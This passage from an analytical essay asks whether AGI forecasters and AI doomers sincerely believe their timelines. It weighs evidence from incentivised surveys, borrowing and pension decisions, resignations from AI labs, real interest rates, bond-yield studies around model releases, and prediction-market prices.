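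That figure is probably too high. If each draw had one winner, a ticket for the right outcome was worth only about ten cents on average, and some people may have been willing to give that up to support Trump. Careless answers may also have inflated the figure. In the second survey, 7.6% of Democrats predicted Trump's return without payment and 8.3% chose the matching ticket, although they had no partisan reason to encourage the rumour. Some may have feared it was true or wanted a consolation prize, but others probably clicked without much thought. Careless Republicans would have chosen the wrong ticket at a similar rate, and the experiment counts them as sincere.

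A ticket also shows only which outcome a person thinks is more likely. Someone who gives Trump's return a 51% chance chooses the same ticket as someone who is certain of it. In a separate analysis, Graham and Yair found that about half of the people who said fraud had decided the election were confident, and the rest were guessing. People who say that AGI will arrive by 2030 could be a similar mix, even if none of them are posturing.

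### The disagreement that remains

People who still give partisan answers when paid to be correct might be sincere, or the payment might be too small. Researchers have tested this by checking whether people also act as if they believe their answers. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, paid people for correct answers and let them look for information first. Payment modestly narrowed the disagreement about facts, but Democrats and Republicans still chose different sources. Payment gave people a reason to avoid friendly sources they knew were unreliable, so they probably trusted the sources they chose.

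In *Sincere or motivated? Partisan bias in advice-taking*, participants judged how competent members of their own party were compared with members of the other. Raising the stakes did not change their answers, but they revised their opinions substantially when they received feedback suggesting that the other side was competent. Their original opinions were apparently sincere and open to evidence, unlike those of Camping's followers, who protected the prophecy by changing its details.

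The most recent large shift in partisan opinion also seems to have been mostly sincere. After Trump won the 2024 election, Democrats' and Republicans' views of the economy reversed unusually sharply. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, Matthew Graham attributed the change to differences in judgment rather than exaggeration.

In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman consider the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political questions limited and ambiguous. They also doubt that paid answers always predict behavior better than unpaid ones. They think partisans often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change, so someone paid to drop one claim will find another and vote the same way.

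If the same is true of AI, a campaigner who predicts AGI by 2028 in public, but by 2035 when money is at stake, might keep campaigning just as hard. The earlier date would be an exaggeration, but the concern would still be genuine. A payment can test a stated probability without showing how much the person's other commitments depend on it.

### How far the results apply to AGI forecasters

The strongest parallel is between Camping's followers and people who expect AI to end the world soon. Both groups expect money to lose its value, and both hold a belief that outsiders find incredible and fellow believers may reward. But Camping's date was only two weeks away, whereas a choice between $5 now and $500 in 2031 would mainly measure patience and trust, especially among people who could borrow elsewhere.

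The partisan experiments differ from the AGI debate in their questions and in what participants had at stake. They mostly asked about published statistics, while nobody can yet look up when AGI will arrive. The participants were ordinary people who gained nothing from their answers except perhaps the satisfaction of supporting their side, which some evidently valued at less than $2. In the AGI debate, hiding or changing an opinion can affect a researcher's job, a writer's income or a company's share price.

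Because of this difference, a changed forecast is more informative than an unchanged one. If a forecaster changes a probability when offered $500, the original figure was probably careless or exaggerated. If the figure stays the same, the forecaster may be sincere, or may value the public position at more than $500. Refusals in the Rapture experiment were informative because the choices were private.

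A promise that honesty will pay can outweigh a small reward for exaggerating, as in Weaver and Prelec's truth-serum experiments, but it does not always remove the exaggeration. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a study of charitable giving in which 81% of people said they would vote to donate in a hypothetical vote, but only 40% did when the donation was real. A similar promise lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, which left more than half of the gap. Critics attribute much stronger motives to AI executives than wanting to look generous in a survey.

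None of these experiments paid AI researchers for their timelines, so they don't measure how much AI researchers exaggerate. To measure that, an experiment would need to vary payment and anonymity separately. Some researchers would give forecasts under their own names and others anonymously, and half of each group would earn money for accuracy on related questions that resolve within a year. If anonymity changed the forecasts but payment did not, having an audience would be the more likely cause of any exaggeration. If payment changed the forecasts even among anonymous researchers, carelessness would be a better explanation.

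Such an experiment would still have trouble detecting exaggeration by a minority of experts. Suppose it split 330 experts, about as many as sit on the LEAP panel, into two equal groups, and the standard deviation of their probabilities of AGI by 2030 was 25 points. The difference between the groups' averages would have a standard error of about 2.75 points. If one expert in five overstated their probability by 20 points and payment made all of them answer honestly, the average would fall by four points, and the experiment would probably miss it. Asking each person twice, first without payment and then with it, would reduce the noise, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

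## Borrowing, saving and market prices as signs of belief

People who expect AGI soon also have to decide how much to borrow, whether to pay into a pension and where to work. These decisions usually involve far more money than a public bet, and people often make them in private. Critics such as Caplan therefore judge sincerity by how people act. Some economists look for signs of the same beliefs in bond prices, which reflect the saving decisions of millions of people.

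### Whether people who expect doom should borrow

In a postscript to *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan writes that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

A simple model shows how large a loan his argument requires. Suppose someone will earn $500,000 over the next five years and, if humanity survives, another $500,000 over the following five years. She doesn't mind whether she spends early or late, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she spends twice as much.

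| Her chance of doom after five years | Best loan at 0% interest | Best loan at 10% a year | Best loan at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $26,000 | None | None |
| 50% | $167,000 | $40,000 | None |
| 90% | $409,000 | $237,000 | $137,000 |

At 10% interest she should borrow nothing unless she puts the chance of doom within five years above 38%. Many people who worry about AI give a number well below that. Scott Alexander's published estimate is a 20% chance of catastrophe, with no five-year deadline. Even someone who is sure that doom will come eventually may doubt that it will come within five years.

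Caplan's argument works better against people whose forecasts are near 90%, but few banks would lend $237,000 without collateral to someone who earns $100,000 a year. Greg Colbourn, who has no stable income, could not get a bank loan. A homeowner could borrow that much against a house, so a homeowner who claims to be 90% sure but has never considered such a loan has more to explain.

Even then, the model assumes that she wants the money for her own enjoyment. Someone who thinks doom is avoidable may prefer to spend her time and income on preventing it. If she needs politicians and donors to listen to her, she also has a reason to avoid reckless debts, which would make her easier to dismiss.

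People who expect AI to kill them soon still have to plan for the chance that they survive. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked readers of the forum LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* One reader, who was trying to be more careful with money, replied that a person with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. Another thought that AI might create a permanent underclass, which would be a reason to save more.

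*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by the New York University economist Caleb Maresca, models a similar motive. In the model, a household's share of the income from AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so people who expect AGI soon have a strong reason to accumulate wealth first. It would be a mistake to infer from their heavy saving that they don't believe their timelines, because that belief is what leads them to save.

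### Pensions and shelters

Some believers do act as Caplan's argument predicts. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left.

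Even someone this pessimistic would usually save something. Under the model above, a person who plans to spend as many years retired as working, with no other income in retirement, should save half of what she earns if there is no risk of doom. She should save a third if doom before retirement has a 50% chance, and an eleventh if it has a 90% chance. Soares still has the account he opened as an engineer at Google, so he would not be destitute if he were wrong.

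Other reasons could explain the same behaviour. Soares left Google for a nonprofit in 2014 and may have had less to save. He also co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the story of his empty pension could help him promote the book's message. But he stopped contributing about nine years before the book came out, when doing so would have brought him little publicity. If his account is accurate, it is good evidence that he has been worried for a long time, though not of the exact probability he gives today.

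A person can also stop saving because of optimism, since someone who expects AI to make everybody rich has as little use for a pension as someone who expects to die before retirement. The Ukrainian site InternetUA notes that Elon Musk has also questioned long-term retirement saving, but his forecast is fundamentally different from the pessimists'.

Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed several AI workers who had changed how they live. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, said he has less money each year than the year before. That fits his short timeline, but many people who leave a highly paid job also run down their savings.

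Price also spoke to a researcher he calls Henry, who sees about a 50% chance that AI will become powerful enough within a few years to threaten everyone's survival. Henry gives a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. He was also planning to build a shelter against engineered diseases from a pressurised tent and air filters, for less than $10,000 including three years of food.

The shelter is weak evidence that Henry believes the 50% figure. If he values his life at $10 million, a $10,000 shelter is worth building if it has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving him, and he could have wanted one in case of an ordinary pandemic. The donations cost much more, though people also give away large shares of their income out of general altruism or because their friends do. Henry's request for a pseudonym suggests he is sincere, since he gained no public reputation from the shelter or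 the donations.

### Resignations and lost income

Nathan Helm-Burger, who staked $1,500 against Barnett and Besiroglu in the 2030 version of their bet, had given up much more income by changing careers. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, he explains that he left a well-paid job as a machine-learning engineer to work on AI safety. He describes the lost income as a "bet against the universe" that leaves him unable to afford an impressive wager. If he gave up $100,000 a year (a hypothetical figure), three years would have cost him 200 times his stake.

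The sacrifice shows that he cares about the problem, but it is weak evidence of when he expects AGI. He could sensibly have changed careers even if he thought AGI had only a 20% chance of arriving within five years, or because he found the research more interesting. The bet he offered Burja is more specific evidence of his timeline. He would risk $1,000 to win $100 if AGI arrived within five years, which has an implied probability of 91%. He could still be exaggerating his confidence, since $1,000 is a small amount to risk.

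Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Gioino, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it may kill everyone before the end of the decade. The journalist Ian Krietzberg, quoted in Fortune (2026), objected that Coxon had revealed nothing about Anthropic's or OpenAI's practices that was not already public. That is a fair criticism of Coxon as a whistleblower, but it does not bear on his sincerity.

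People who leave an AI company usually lose their salary and any shares they have not yet earned the right to keep. This makes resignation costly for someone who is only posturing, but less so if their existing shares have already made them rich. People may also resign because they are exhausted, have quarrelled with managers or see the prospect of a public career.

Employees who stay may be just as worried as those who resign. Before Coxon resigned, Soares advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead, and later said he was glad Coxon had ignored the advice. If one of the most pessimistic people in the field could recommend staying, critics can't infer that employees' fears are insincere from the fact that they still draw a salary.

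### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. By transformative AI they mean technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. They argue that expecting either one should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation:

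1. An extra dollar matters less to people when they are richer, so they prefer to spread their spending over time.
2. If they expect rapid growth, they expect to be richer later, so they save less and borrow more now.
3. If they expect extinction, they doubt that they will live to use their savings, so they also save less.
4. With fewer people willing to lend and more wanting to borrow, real interest rates rise.

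The simplest version is the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures impatience, and it rises with the risk of extinction. The term σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Investors unsure about AI would demand something in between. The next table uses the same values, on the assumption that every investor agrees on the probability in the first column.

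| Probability | Ten-year real rate if this is the chance of extinction within the decade | Ten-year real rate if this is the chance that 30% growth begins in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 8.9% | 6.8% |

If everyone shared Soares's view, the US government would have to pay about 9% a year above inflation to borrow for ten years.

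The argument needs evidence that real interest rates respond to expected growth. Earlier studies had mostly estimated real rates by subtracting a guess about inflation from ordinary bond yields, and often found a weak relationship or none. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields are already real rates. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, and these bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the pattern rests on few independent observations. Chow and colleagues also found that rates rose with professional forecasters' growth expectations in a survey covering 89 countries.

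The argument first appeared in a forum post in January 2023, when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over the following 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

### Reasons rates might not rise

Under the Ramsey rule, growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that this depends on the kind of growth. If AI mainly invents new products that people badly want, such as cures for ageing, money could remain as valuable to rich people as it is now, and they would keep saving for those products. Rates could also stay flat if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours'. Chow and colleagues discuss both possibilities and point out that a risk of extinction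 would still raise rates.

Unlike growth, uncertainty lowers interest rates, because people save more when they fear they might be among the losers. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, this effect subtracts half the variance of growth from the interest rate when σ is 1. A standard deviation of 20 percentage points in growth would therefore lower the real rate by two percentage points.

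Inequality may be the most serious difficulty. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a later paper by Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. In this model, shareholders gain most from AI, while people who buy safe bonds gain little or lose their wages and so save more. Yet in Maresca's 2025 model, competition to be wealthy before AI arrives raises one-year rates to 10–16%, from about 3% without it. These opposite predictions come from different assumptions about who will own AI, and nobody yet knows which assumptions are right.

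### Bond yields around AI model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved around the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around a release and stayed lower for about six weeks.

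Other news also affects bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Allowing for the number of bonds they tested, changes as large as those within 15 trading days of a release would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For 30 trading days the figure was 13%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

They then sorted the releases by whether the median forecast on Metaculus' main AGI question moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around the release date. Yields fell by a large amount around the 17 releases, but the fall around the rest was statistically insignificant. Investors therefore seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted.

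A simple model can explain the fall only if each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme event such as extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the changes would total 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively. Andrews and Farboodi consider such changes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

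Comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones could also show whether the releases had changed only the chance that money would become worthless. That change alone would move the prices of both bonds in the same proportion if they matured on the same day. But their relative price moved at longer maturities, so investors must have changed their minds about something else as well, possibly inflation.

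The results would fit Maresca's explanation, that the buyers of safe bonds lose from AI, or one in which AI enriches people who save most of what they gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The cost of insuring against a US default did not fall much around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) makes the results harder still to interpret, because it finds that yields fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

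If interest rates can either rise or fall when investors take AGI seriously, the level of rates can't show how likely investors think AGI is.

### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since the argument began. On September 17, 2026, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.653%, the highest at such a sale since 2008, according to 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026). The equivalent 30-year yield had reached 2.973% in August.

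The rise in yields is usually attributed to causes other than AI. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes it mostly to the inflation shock of the war in Iran and to heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, also emphasised inflation. But fear of inflation alone should mainly raise ordinary yields, and Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February was in real rates. Borrowing and the Federal Reserve's first rate rise since 2023 probably explain more of that increase than fear of inflation does. AI companies' borrowing for data centres may also have contributed, and it would push rates up even if no lender expected AGI.

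Under the assumptions behind the table of probabilities, a ten-year rate of 2.65% implies at most about a 6% chance of extinction within the decade. This suggests that investors as a group do not share Soares's view, but it isn't evidence that Soares doesn't hold it.

A forecaster who accepts the interest-rate argument could bet on higher rates by selling borrowed bonds and buying them back later. *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%, a great result* (Enna, 2026) reports on a July sale of ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds. Someone who bet against those bonds then would have gained about 2% before costs by mid-September, as their real yield rose by a fifth of a percentage point. The rise was mostly due to war and government debt, so the profit would not have shown that the forecaster was right about AGI.

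### Prediction markets on AGI

Traders can bet on AGI directly through a prediction market contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by a certain date. They often read the contract's price as a probability, but a distant deadline distorts the price. With interest rates at 5%, a dollar in four years is worth about 82 cents today, so even someone certain that AGI will not arrive by then should pay no more than that for the opposite contract. The AGI contract could therefore trade at 18 cents even if nobody thought AGI had any chance of arriving in time. A trader who thought the chance was 50% would buy it only below 41 cents and bet against it only above 59. An exchange that pays interest on deposits can remove most of this distortion, but the price will still be too low if traders expect a dollar to matter less after AGI.

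Play money avoids some of these problems, but it lets people posture without financial risk, as a pundit could by backing an early date on Manifold. Traders there can still produce useful estimates because they care about their rankings.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. Metaculus, which collects forecasts without a betting market, has asked since 2016 whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Andrews and Farboodi report that the forecast has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023. The date on the main AGI question moved later around 13 model releases, but around those same releases the probability on the 2040 question fell only once and rose three times. Participation also varies widely. By June 4, 2026, more than 1,900 people had forecast on the main AGI question, but only 144 had forecast when world output would first grow by 30% in a year.

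People with more money also have more influence on a market price. If traders value dollars as the borrowing model assumes, the price settles at their wealth-weighted average credence. Suppose ten believers put AGI by 2030 at 90%, ninety sceptics put it at 10%, and each has $1,000. The contract will cost 18 cents. If another sceptic arrives with $1 million, the price will fall to 11 cents, although none of the believers has changed their mind.

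The price therefore can't show whether any particular believer is sincere, and a pundit who gives 60% when the market price is 18% may simply disagree with the market. But the market offers the pundit a standing bet at good odds, in which an exchange guarantees payment and no hostile challenger writes the terms. An honest person may still ignore such an offer, as Scott Sumner did when he didn't open an account in 2024. If a pundit did trade, the account records would be evidence of what the pundit believed, particularly if the pundit had never expected anyone to see them.
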